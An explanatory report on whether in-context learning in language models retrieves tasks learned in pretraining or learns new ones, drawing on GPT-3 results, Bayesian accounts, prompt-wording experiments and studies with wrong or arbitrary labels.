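# In-context learning as retrieval of tasks and patterns seen in pretraining

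## What does it mean to say that a prompt retrieves a task?

In-context learning is a language model's improvement at a task when its prompt, the text a user gives it to continue, contains material about that task. The model's internal settings don't change. The prompt usually contains a few worked examples, such as film reviews each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and then a new review with the verdict left blank. Despite the name, researchers disagree about whether the model learns anything from such a prompt. The retrieval view holds that it doesn't, and that the examples only pick out the task the user wants from the many the model can already do. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, still lists this view as one of several competing accounts, under the heading "representation camp".

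### Pretraining, prompts and the GPT-3 puzzle

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of setting the weights. An algorithm feeds the network stretches of text from a very large collection, checks how much probability it gave to the token that came next, and alters the weights to raise that probability. Nobody sorts the text by task or trains the model to learn from examples.

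After pretraining, a user can pose a task as a piece of text to continue. Here is a complete prompt for sentiment classification, the task of judging whether a text is favourable, lightly adapted from one in *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024):

```
Text: the part where nothing's happening
Label: negative
Text: a smile on your face
Label:
```

The first two lines are a demonstration, an input and its output. The last two give the test input and leave its output blank, and the model answers correctly if "positive" is its most likely next token. The prompt never mentions sentiment or includes the word "positive".

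This is a one-shot prompt, because it has one demonstration. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, fixed the vocabulary. Their zero-shot prompts had an instruction in ordinary language and no demonstrations. Their few-shot prompts typically had between 10 and 100, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens their model could take at once. The model was OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and these are its accuracies, in per cent, on five of their tests:

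| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Removing stray symbols from between a word's letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With the same 175 billion weights, the model cleans up a word in 8% of cases when the prompt contains no demonstrations and in 67% when it contains a hundred. In ordinary machine learning, accuracy rises because training changes the weights, but here only the input changed.

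In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) point out that pretraining minimises the sum of prediction errors across positions in the text, and that the lowest possible error at each position is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier tokens are known. For any source whose statistics do not change with position, that uncertainty can only fall or stay level as the context grows. Context does not help predict tosses of a coin with a known bias, and if a source's only rule is that it never produces two 1s in a row, only the previous token helps. Ordinary text has structure at every length, so a good predictor with frozen weights should keep improving as it gets further into a document. The argument covers sequences that resemble the training data, and Riechers and colleagues leave stranger prompts to later work. It also leaves open whether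 the extra context helps the model identify a familiar task or work out a new one.

Brown and colleagues noted that ambiguity but did not resolve it. Some of their results look like task identification. In LAMBADA, the answer is always the single word that ends the passage, but nothing in the passage indicates this to a model that merely continues text, so the model also assigns probability to other sensible continuations. Demonstrations in a fill-in-the-blank format show that one word is required. One demonstration did worse than none, and the paper suggests this may be because models need several to recognise the pattern. With more demonstrations, GPT-3's score eventually rose by ten points, but it seems unlikely that the gain came from learning to read.

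For tasks such as symbol removal, by contrast, Brown and colleagues argue that GPT-3 "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", since it can rarely do them zero-shot and such artificial exercises are unlikely to occur in the training text. They cannot confirm that the training text contains no such exercises. Their inference has another weak point, because a model that has the skill can still score low zero-shot if the instruction fails to call it up. They place the tasks on a spectrum, with translation, which GPT-3 must have learned in pretraining, towards one end and word-scrambling towards the other.

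### Three claims under one name

People who say that a prompt "retrieves" something may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The narrowest claim is instance retrieval, in which the model recalls a particular text or test item that it memorised, including the answer. Brown and colleagues roughly checked for this in arithmetic by searching the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions and 2,000 three-digit subtractions from their test set. They found only 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions, yet GPT-3's few-shot accuracy was 80.2% on addition and 94.2% on subtraction. Its mistakes included failures to carry a 1, an error typical of calculation rather than lookup. The search covered only two ways of writing each problem, so it will have missed some copies, but hardly enough to explain that accuracy. Memorised items may still explain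 scores on other tests.

The debate centres on task retrieval, the claim that the model recalls a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as from reviews to verdicts, that it could already compute before it was given the prompt. The particular review can be new. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) makes the same distinction for models trained on regression problems, where retrieval covers new sequences as long as they come from a task seen in pretraining. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, call this "task location", and others call it task recognition.

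Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) define task recognition exactly in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. A model is merely recognising the task if its prediction for a new input would be the same given the demonstrations' inputs and labels as two separate sets, with no information about which label belongs to which input. For example, a set of film reviews and the labels "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, and the model can then use its prior knowledge to classify a new review.

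Task learning is the opposing claim, that the model learns a new mapping from the demonstrations. To do this, it needs to see which inputs are paired with which labels. Pan and colleagues isolate task learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and reshuffling the assignment for every prompt, so that "0" can stand for praise in one prompt and complaint in the next. The model then can't infer the mapping from the label words or the template.

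The third sense, procedure retrieval, falls awkwardly between the other two. Suppose that pretraining gave the model general ways of using context, such as copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a word, swapping two items, or fitting a line through pairs of numbers. The model then applies a stored procedure to the content of the demonstrations. A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes a synthetic task in which the correct label for a sport is an animal and the correct label for a vegetable is a sport. This convention is unlikely to appear in any corpus, yet the model's labels were almost all correct when it was given examples. The post's suggested explanation is that permuting labels is a general operation, useful for predicting ordinary text, which the model can combine with categories it already has.

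The claims come apart when an experimenter corrupts the labels, changes the task or adds demonstrations.

| | Wrong labels in the demonstrations | An unfamiliar task | More demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance retrieval | Little effect on memorised items | Failure, even on new items of a familiar task | Little gain once the prompt has cued the text |
| Task retrieval | Little effect while other features still identify the task | Failure, or answers to a similar known task | Quick gains, then a plateau |
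| Procedure retrieval | Answers follow the wrong labels | Success if a stored procedure fits | Gains for as long as the content remains uncertain |
| Task learning | Answers follow the wrong labels | Success | Continuing gains |

The last two rows are almost the same, so someone who counts procedure retrieval as retrieval can also count most results that look like learning. Pan and colleagues concede this when they note that the mechanisms behind task learning might amount to an advanced form of recognition. This report returns later to whether such a broad definition leaves the view with any content. From here on, "the retrieval view" means task retrieval unless otherwise noted.

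A conventional learning algorithm has nothing to learn from random labels, so if a model's accuracy survives them, the model cannot be getting its mapping from the demonstrations. A small drop in accuracy, however, does not refute retrieval. The Stanford AI Lab post lists four features of a prompt that can help to identify a task: the kind of input, the set of possible outputs, the format, and the pairing of inputs with outputs. Random labels spoil only the pairing, so a model that uses all four features to retrieve a task should do slightly worse. Pan and colleagues' definition is stricter, because it rules out any use of the pairing. Consistently reversed labels might retrieve the task "say the opposite", if the model knows it.

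A model can also both retrieve a task and learn from the prompt. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, analyse an idealised predictor whose training tasks are linear functions that fall into clusters. Each demonstration changes how much weight the predictor gives each cluster, which is retrieval, and moves its estimate within a cluster towards the data, which is learning. Under mild assumptions, retrieval dominates when there are few demonstrations and learning dominates when there are many. Wrong labels should therefore do little harm at first and more later, as the predictor starts to fit them. A few correct demonstrations can also increase error before further ones reduce it, if the early ones happen to point to the wrong known task. A comparison at a single prompt length would miss both effects.

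### The simplest formal version

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) describe task retrieval mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their account, a document is coherent because an unstated "latent concept" governs all its sentences. Short biographies, for example, tend to give name, then nationality, then occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer from the opening sentences what kind of document it is in. It can make the same inference from a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". On this account, it infers the biographical concept from the first two sentences, and the fact about Curie is already in its weights.

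Put a fixed list of tasks in place of the concepts, and the inference is Bayes' rule:

P(task | prompt) ∝ P(task) × P(prompt | task)

P(task) is the prior, the weight a task has before the prompt begins, which reflects how common the task was in pretraining. P(prompt | task) is the probability that the task would have generated the prompt. Multiplying the two for each task on the list, then dividing each product by the sum of them all so that the results add up to one, gives each task's weight in light of the prompt. The model's prediction is the average of what it would predict under each task, using those weights. The network doesn't have to contain an explicit list of tasks, as long as its outputs behave as if it had one.

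A small example shows the rule at work. Let the list have two entries: sentiment classification, with a prior of 0.9, and topic classification, with a prior of 0.1. The user wants topics, and the demonstrations are news sentences with labels such as "finance". Suppose each demonstration is four times likelier under topic than under sentiment. The odds on topic start at 1 to 9, and every demonstration multiplies them by four:

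- after one demonstration, 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or 0.31;
- after two, 16 to 9, which is 16/25, or 0.64;
- after three, 64 to 9, which is 64/73, or 0.88.

Now suppose the model names the right topic nine times out of ten when topic is the task, and never when sentiment is. Its chance of a correct answer rises from 0.09 with no demonstrations to 0.28 with one, 0.58 with two and 0.79 with three. This is the same pattern as GPT-3's, but the model learns nothing about topics, because the priors and likelihoods were in place before the user typed anything. The curve plateaus because it can approach but never pass 0.90, the accuracy the model already had on the topic task.

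This account also allows for wrong labels, which can slow retrieval without preventing it. Suppose shuffling the labels only cuts the factor from four to three, because the news sentences and topic words still suggest the topic task. The probabilities after one, two and three demonstrations then become 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

Real prompts are messier, because a list of unrelated examples is odd text. A biography does not go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", and every such join counts as misleading evidence. The main theorem of Xie and colleagues gives a condition under which inference still works, assuming the model fits its pretraining distribution perfectly. If the evidence inside each demonstration against every rival concept is larger than the error from the joins, each rival's weight shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate, and in the limit the predictions are as accurate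 as possible. Longer demonstrations help because they add evidence without adding joins.

The theorem also assumes, as Xie and colleagues state openly, that the concept behind the prompt is one of those behind the pretraining data. A task that is not among them has a prior of zero, so no number of demonstrations can give it any weight. Suppose the user in the example labels sentences "finance" when they have an even number of words and "sport" when they have an odd number. The weights on sentiment and topic must still add up to one, and the model will grow confident in whichever fits less badly. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) makes the same point about training on a finite set of tasks, where the optimal policy is to treat every new context as one of them.

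Xie and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts, trained a small network on it, and gave it prompts with up to 64 demonstrations. Accuracy rose with more demonstrations when the prompts came from those five concepts, but in-context learning failed when they came from five new ones.

Selection can explain how a model picks up more tasks if the list it selects from is longer. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024) distinguishes the hypothesis that models select among the tasks they met in pretraining from the hypothesis that they select among compositions of those tasks. Under the second hypothesis, a model with translation and capitalisation on its list would also have "translate, then capitalise". Xie and colleagues suggest something similar with operations such as copying and reordering. But unless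 the list includes every possible task, some tasks still have zero probability, and a model that picks up one of those from its prompt did not get it by selection.

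## Can a well-written prompt replace the examples?

If demonstrations only help a model select a task it already knows, anything else that identifies the same task should work as well, including a few well-chosen words. Reynolds and McDonell used this idea to argue for task location, against the common interpretation that GPT-3 learns from the examples as it reads them.

A language model is unlikely to learn to translate French into English from the examples in its prompt. Ten sentence pairs contain a tiny part of French vocabulary and grammar, and a reader who knew no French could not use them to translate an eleventh sentence on another subject. If the model translates that sentence well, its knowledge of French must come from its weights. The model might still use the examples to identify the task and the layout the user wants. If that is their only use, it should score as well with a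 prompt that gives the same information without examples, so Reynolds and McDonell looked for such a prompt.

### The French translation test

They used Babbage and Curie, two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered through its API, the interface by which outside programs send prompts to its models. Curie is the larger. They first reran prompts in the style of the GPT-3 paper, then tried two of their own. The simpler one names the two languages and adds colons:

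```
French: [the sentence to translate]
English:
```

The other gives a French phrase followed by the words "the masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English". The scores below are in BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words and short phrases also occur in a human reference translation.

| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
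| GPT-3 style, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3 style, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| GPT-3 style, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Plain colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Plain colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Plain colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |
| OpenAI's published figures | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI's published figures | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| OpenAI's published figures | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |

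On Curie, the plain prompt with no examples beats the GPT-3-style prompt with ten by more than five points. The GPT-3-style prompt scores 18.7 with no examples. Adding ten examples raises that score by 9.2 points, while switching to the plain prompt raises it by 14.6. Adding ten examples to the plain prompt gains only another 0.1 points. Someone who had tested only the GPT-3-style prompt would have concluded that the examples gave Curie a skill it already had.

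The low zero-shot scores came partly from answers that were not translations. Reynolds and McDonell noticed that the model often wrote another French sentence, or printed blanks and underscores as if for a student to fill in. Both are reasonable ways to continue the text. A French sentence after "Translate French to English:" could be the first of several, whereas a line that begins "English:" would probably continue in English. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) suggests another reason why the plain prompt works. It attributes the translation ability of base models (those with only pretraining) to bilingual snippets in their training text, which typically give a language's name, a colon and a sentence.

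Non-attempts could lower a model's score considerably. If BLEU were a simple average over sentences, a model that translated 56% of the sentences at the 33.3 level and scored zero on the rest would get about 19. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that removing the non-attempts would bring the zero-shot and 64-shot scores much closer together, and perhaps make them equal, but they did not test this.

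They also found that adding a single example to the plain prompt lowered Curie's score by 5.7 points and Babbage's by 5.5. In the outputs, GPT-3 had treated the example as part of a continuing story, so its content appeared in the translation of an unrelated sentence. With ten examples the scores recovered, perhaps because no story connects ten unrelated pairs. If the model were learning French from the example, it would be odd for a correct sentence pair to make it worse at French. This drop does not rule out learning, though, since in Lin and Lee's analysis a predictor that both retrieves and learns can also get worse before it gets better.

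### How much the comparison proves

Reynolds and McDonell published numbers for only one task, translation from French, because they lacked money and time. They report that simple format changes also improved most of the worst zero-shot prompts in the GPT-3 paper, particularly for question answering, but they give no figures. Translation is also about as favourable a case as they could have picked for showing that a prompt can replace examples. Ten examples might well teach someone to remove stray symbols from a word, but few people would claim that ten sentence pairs teach a language.

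The result is weaker on the smaller model, Babbage. It scores 23.5 with the plain zero-shot prompt, 25.1 with ten GPT-3-style examples, and 26.5 with the translator prompt, so the claim still holds if one may choose the better of the two zero-shot prompts. However, these gaps are small, and the table has no error margins.

OpenAI's 64-example score of 38.3 is higher than anything Reynolds and McDonell measured. API limits kept them from repeating that test, so their own runs stop at ten examples. They also had to guess, probably wrongly, which published models corresponded to Babbage and Curie. They assumed the GPT-3 versions with 6.7 billion and 13 billion weights. EleutherAI, a research group, later ran Babbage and Curie through standard tests, and their scores matched those of the versions with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion. EleutherAI calls the match only suggestive. If it is right, Curie's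 33.3 should be compared with the published 36.4 in the Babbage column, which reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.1.

Even that gap may not be real, because the two sets of measurements disagree where they overlap. With one example, Curie scored 24.1 in the rerun, while OpenAI had reported 31.6 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. It is unclear whether 54 more examples would have lifted Curie above its best zero-shot score. If they did, the rise could come partly from fewer non-attempts and partly from the model learning, on a small scale, how the reference translators liked to phrase things.

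Even if the scores had matched exactly, that would show only that examples are dispensable when the model can already do the task. Models could still learn other tasks from examples. Equal scores can also hide effects that cancel out. If the content of one example lowers Curie's score by several points, the content of ten may lower it too, and a score of 33.4 could be the net result of a benefit and a harm. The test is also conclusive only when a zero-shot prompt succeeds, which shows that the ability was in the weights. If every zero-shot prompt fails, either the ability is missing or nobody has found the right wording.

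Reynolds and McDonell write that GPT-3 is "often not actually learning the task during run time", and that the examples' "primary function" is to locate a task. This is a weaker claim than people sometimes attribute to them. Their table supports it for French, with some doubt about the upper end of the range.

### Three ways to specify a task

On this view, examples are only one way to locate a task, and Reynolds and McDonell describe two others. One is to name the task directly, with a word such as "translate" or a longer description, such as rewriting a paragraph so that a seven-year-old can follow it. They include the plain colon prompt here too, because its layout implies the task. A name is very compact, since "Translate French to English" covers every possible sentence pair, but it doesn't explain how to translate, so it works only if the model can already do that.

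The second way is demonstration, which suits tasks that have an unusual output format or are easier to show than to describe. Reynolds and McDonell think it works because ordinary text is full of repeated patterns in which only the contents change. But the model reads the examples as one continuous text and may not treat them as separate cases, which is how the single French example hurt performance.

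The third way is to invoke a familiar character or situation, which they call a memetic proxy. To get an answer from a particular moral outlook, a user can ask what Gandhi would say instead of describing the outlook in detail. If a user wants thorough, simple explanations and wants the model to point out mistakes, listing those demands might produce a comic dialogue in which the model finds fault with everything. They argue that presenting the conversation as one between a teacher and a student implies the same demands and is more reliable. The masterful translator seems to be a proxy of this kind. GPT-3 learned from text by both good and bad translators, and the word "masterful" makes a good translation more likely.

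The Bayesian account treats all three as evidence about the task. In the earlier choice between sentiment and topic classification, each demonstration multiplied the odds on topic by four. A phrase that is 64 times as likely to precede topic classification as sentiment classification would therefore shift the odds as much as three demonstrations. If no common phrase describes the task, the user has to build up the same odds with examples.

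### Do examples still help current models?

GPT-3 was trained only to continue text. Developers have since trained most widely used models to follow instructions (instruction-tuned models), and some to write out their reasoning at length before answering (reasoning models). If examples mainly show a model which task to do, they should matter less to a model that can follow a written instruction.

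In school mathematics, a well-written prompt can largely replace the examples. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models on 1,319 primary-school word problems and 5,000 competition problems. Their examples included worked solutions (chain of thought), and every prompt also told the model to reason step by step. With correct scoring, eight examples did about as well as none, or worse, for most of the stronger models. The examples had initially seemed to help on the word problems because the usual scoring program took the last number in the response as the answer. Models without examples often put the answer in a box, as instructed, where the program could miss it. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" barely hurt the largest model, which has 72 billion weights.

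Weaker and older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still gained clearly from examples after the correction. Cheng and colleagues infer that the examples supply reasoning steps that these models struggle to produce alone. A defender of the retrieval view could reply that weaker models have the ability but follow instructions less well, so "reason step by step" fails to elicit it. The scores are consistent with both explanations. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar split on inferences from generalisations that have exceptions, such as "birds fly". Examples raised Llama 2 Chat 7B's accuracy by 29 points and Claude 3 Haiku's by 25, but did little for most of the best models and lowered Claude 3 Opus's by 7.

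A model can get the same score with and without examples but miss different problems. On the word problems, Cheng and colleagues found that LLaMA3.1-8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight, but it got only 91 problems wrong both times. They attribute this to incidental variation, and a harmless rewording of the instruction might change which problems it misses just as much. Still, the examples evidently affected its answers.

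Examples may not help with a task that models do poorly zero-shot. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) asked GPT-5 which of two research ideas would turn out better. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 scored 61.1% without examples and 60.4% with three. Much smaller models did better after training on thousands of labelled pairs, so the task can be learned. Three examples were not enough to teach it to GPT-5, or to bring out any greater ability it might already have had. The French argument therefore also applies to a task the model had not mastered beforehand.

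The results for reasoning models conflict. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduces an open reasoning model of the same name, reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and advises users to describe the problem and the output format instead. In *Absurd World* (2026), which sets puzzles in distorted versions of the everyday world, a later release of the model fell from a perfect score to between 88% and 98% when given examples.

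To find out why examples can hurt reasoning models, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five smaller models high-quality solutions to problems that closely resembled the test question. One example lowered accuracy on a mathematics competition by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. Some models copied steps from the example as if the two problems were the same, much as GPT-3 had carried over the content of a single French sentence. But when the models first extracted general lessons from an example and then solved the problem without seeing the example's solution, they did better than with no example. Extra computation may account for part of that gain, although the method also beat other ways of using more computation on an answer.

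Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, report the opposite for most of the models they tested, which included smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They also tried the phrase "Let's think step by step" in place of examples, which makes their results a direct test of whether words can do the same job. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of the 32-billion-weight model:

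| Test | Question only | With the phrase | With five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school word problems | 82.7 | 92.0 | 83.2 |
| Competition problems (MATH) | 42.3 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| Olympiad qualifier (AIME 2024) | 10.0 | 13.3 | 43.3 |

On the first test the phrase beats the examples, and on the second it produces nine-tenths of the gain that the examples do. On the third, which has only 30 problems, the model gets 3 right with the question alone, 4 with the phrase and 13 with the examples. But the question-only scores are suspiciously low. The smallest model in the series solved 5.7% of the primary-school problems, and many responses to bare questions contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. These responses look like the non-attempts of 2021. If so, the examples may have got the models to work through the problems properly without teaching them any mathematics.

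Outside mathematics, examples can still make a large difference. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models that almost always answered "no" when asked whether a phrase was of a certain grammatical type. Adding examples to the prompt largely fixed this, and two of the three models then reached about 85%. This fits task location well. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 also gained from examples when sorting product reviews into five levels, rising from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. So the "consistently" in its developers' claim does not hold for every task. The boundary between a four-star and a five-star review is a convention that is hard to put into words, and the examples may have taught the model where it lies or only led it to use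 a rating pattern it had already learned in pretraining.

The number of examples also matters, but its effect varies by model. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) compared five models and found that the best number ranged from zero to eight. Llama 3.3 70B's F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1, was 0.27 lower with two examples than with none, and partly recovered with more. The plain French prompt showed a similar dip. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), going from four examples to eight raised Phi-4's score on calendar and clock calculations from 41.0% to 46.4% and left Mistral's at about 36%.

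The first step of the French argument, that a few pairs can't teach a language, is weaker when the language is rare and the prompt contains many examples. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026) cites substantial gains in translation into Bemba and Kurdish when Gemini 1.5 Pro received hundreds or thousands of examples. Some prompts also contain information that no model could have stored. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) used small invented maps whose locations were names of fruit. The prompt conveyed the map, and the task was to name the fruit two steps to the right. With 32 examples and almost no room for written reasoning, GPT-6.1-Terra answered over 80% correctly. The examples may only have shown the model which question to answer, but it had to get the map from the prompt.

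None of this recent work can show that the tasks came from pretraining. A strong zero-shot score means that the model had the ability by the end of training, but later training may have added it or made it easier to call up with an instruction. Cheng and colleagues left out base models because their outputs were too unstable, and they suspect that their models absorbed step-by-step reasoning during both pretraining and later training. A drop in accuracy with examples doesn't settle the question either, since a reasoning model trained mostly on questions without examples may perform badly when the prompt is full of solved problems. The old GPT-3 table is therefore better evidence of where the ability comes from than most of the newer results. To find out what examples contribute when they do help, an experimenter has to leave them in the prompt and change their content, for instance by giving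 the reviews the wrong ratings.

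## Does it matter whether the examples are correct?

If demonstrations only show a model which familiar task the user wants, wrong labels should do little harm. If the model instead learns how to match inputs to labels from the demonstrations, it should copy their mistakes. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups tested this by giving models random, reversed or meaningless labels. The first results favoured retrieval, but tests with larger models and longer prompts made the evidence less clear.

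### Random labels do little harm on average

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, compared demonstrations that had correct labels with demonstrations whose labels were drawn at random from the task's list. They used 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, and normally put 16 demonstrations in each prompt. They tested six networks, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion, and ran each in two ways, which they count as 12 models. The direct method picks the label that is most probable after the test input. The channel method puts each possible label first and picks the one that makes the input most probable. To save money, they ran the two largest networks on only six datasets.

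Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly every model, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. A random label is right half the time when there are only two options, so Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. With these, GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its gain from demonstrations in multiple choice. In classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no demonstrations.

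The number of demonstrations also had less effect than we would expect if the model were learning the task from them. Scores hardly rose beyond eight demonstrations, whether the labels were correct or random, as the task retrieval account predicts.

To find out what the models did use, Min and colleagues spoiled other parts of the demonstrations:

- Unrelated sentences in place of the inputs lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings.
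- Random English words in place of the labels cost the direct method 5 to 16 points. The channel method lost at most 2, probably because it never has to produce a label.
- Leaving out all the labels, or all the inputs, made the demonstrations about as useful as none.

The models evidently needed the examples to show what kind of text they would be given, which answers were possible, and that an answer follows each text. A user with no labelled data could therefore pair some texts with random labels and still get most of the benefit.

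Min and colleagues conclude that these models do not learn new tasks from a prompt if learning means picking up the correspondence between inputs and labels. They accept that the models do learn in a broader sense, which includes adapting to the kind of text and the format. They agree with Reynolds and McDonell that the ability comes from pretraining, but disagree that demonstrations are unnecessary, because they consider demonstrations the least ambiguous way to ask for a task.

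MetaICL, a GPT-2 model trained further on prompts full of demonstrations, lost less than one point when the labels were random, although this training might be expected to make it rely more on the demonstrations. Min and colleagues suspect that the training encourages a model to use the easiest clues, such as the format, and to ignore the pairing of inputs with labels, which is harder to use.

### The average hides large differences between tasks

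Wrong labels can't do much harm to a model that was already guessing. Min and colleagues note that several of their models, when run with the direct method, did not significantly beat guessing on many of the classification datasets. By contrast, wrong labels cost GPT-J nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. Averaging both kinds of case together makes the harm from wrong labels look small.

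Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, therefore analysed 17 classification datasets separately, using GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX. For each dataset, they varied the share of correct labels and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracies. They call the slope of this line the sensitivity. The average sensitivity in their set-up was 0.309, so making one more percent of the labels wrong lowered accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points, and going from all correct to all wrong lowered it by about 31. Individual slopes ran from slightly below zero to 0.815. The highest was for a hate-speech dataset on which GPT-J's accuracy fell by about 80 points. Where the slope was under 0.1, the model usually performed poorly on the task to begin with.

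They also measured how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

effect ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations)

For example, if a model scores 50% with no demonstrations, 65% with random labels and 70% with correct ones, the ratio is 5/20, or 0.25, meaning that random labels still provide three-quarters of the benefit. The ratio also varied widely between datasets.

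Much of the disagreement with Min and colleagues comes from reasonable choices about how to run the test. Wrong labels affect results less with the channel method than with the direct method, and less when the prompt describes the task at length. Going from one example to 16 made models more sensitive to wrong labels. Sensitivity also increased with model size up to about 6 billion weights, then levelled off.

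The two groups also measured slightly different things. In a two-label task, labels that are always wrong consistently reverse the right ones, and a model could learn that rule, whereas random labels follow no rule. Min and colleagues point out that the other group's analysis estimates the effect of random labels by interpolating from reversed ones. By that estimate, making half the labels wrong would lower performance by about 15 points, but this assumes that performance falls in a straight line as the share of wrong labels rises.

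The hate-speech result is also hard to interpret because one label is much more common than the other in that dataset, so reversing the labels changes which one appears most often in the prompt. A model that favours the most common label would then fail badly without having learned anything about hate speech. Yoo and colleagues checked this by balancing the labels in the demonstrations for several imbalanced datasets. The average slope was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J, so label frequencies can't explain the whole effect.

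### Reversed and meaningless labels separate large models from small ones

Consistently reversed labels give a sharper test than random ones because the demonstrations then point to the opposite answer from the model's prior knowledge. Wei et al. (2023) ran this test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, using six two-label tasks and 16 demonstrations per label in each prompt. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that ignores the reversal keeps its usual score, while one that follows it falls below 50%.

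When the labels in the demonstrations were reversed, small models barely changed their answers, but the largest models in some families did follow the demonstrations. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label reversed, while a complete reversal of its answers would have given 9.7%. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, even at 175 billion weights. The demonstrations seem to have weakened these GPT-3 models' prior knowledge without replacing it.

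Size therefore can't be the only factor. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its newer models, which also differed from GPT-3 in their training. PaLM gives a cleaner comparison because its three versions (8, 62 and 540 billion weights) shared training data and procedure.

The retrieval view can still explain how a model follows reversed labels, since the model might simply recognise the task "say the opposite". Lu and colleagues ruled out this explanation by replacing "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", which have no usual connection with reviews. Small models lost much more accuracy from this change than large ones, and extra demonstrations helped the large ones more. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was close to chance at 8 and 62 billion weights and well above it at 540 billion. OpenAI's largest Codex model exceeded 80% on the same test, while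 the two smaller ones were near chance.

They also replaced the text inputs with lists of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. The label depended on whether a weighted sum of the numbers exceeded an unstated threshold. The largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points and the smaller ones by no more than 9. No fact about the labels foo and bar or the particular numbers could have helped, but a general procedure for finding patterns in labelled numbers might have helped. The result therefore counts against task retrieval but not against procedure retrieval.

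Instruction tuning had a mixed effect. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did better than PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar", and its smallest model beat the corresponding PaLM by 9.6 points. But with reversed labels, no Flan-PaLM model fell clearly below 50%. Lu and colleagues infer that instruction tuning improves learning from demonstrations but increases reliance on the usual meanings of label words even more. It need not stop models from following reversed labels altogether, because text-davinci-002, which did follow them, belongs to OpenAI's instruction-tuned family.

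Pan and colleagues found a similar division by size. They gave 16 classification datasets to three families of models, with correct labels, with random labels to isolate recognition, and with reshuffled numbers to isolate learning. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of the smallest and largest GPT-3 models at detecting hateful tweets:

| Model and labels | 8 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
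|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (350 million weights), random | 52 | 51 | 48 |
| Ada, arbitrary numbers | 51 | 51 | 52 |
| Ada, correct | 54 | 52 | 53 |
| Davinci (175 billion weights), random | 56 | 56 | 57 |
| Davinci, arbitrary numbers | 55 | 60 | 64 |
| Davinci, correct | 59 | 64 | 66 |

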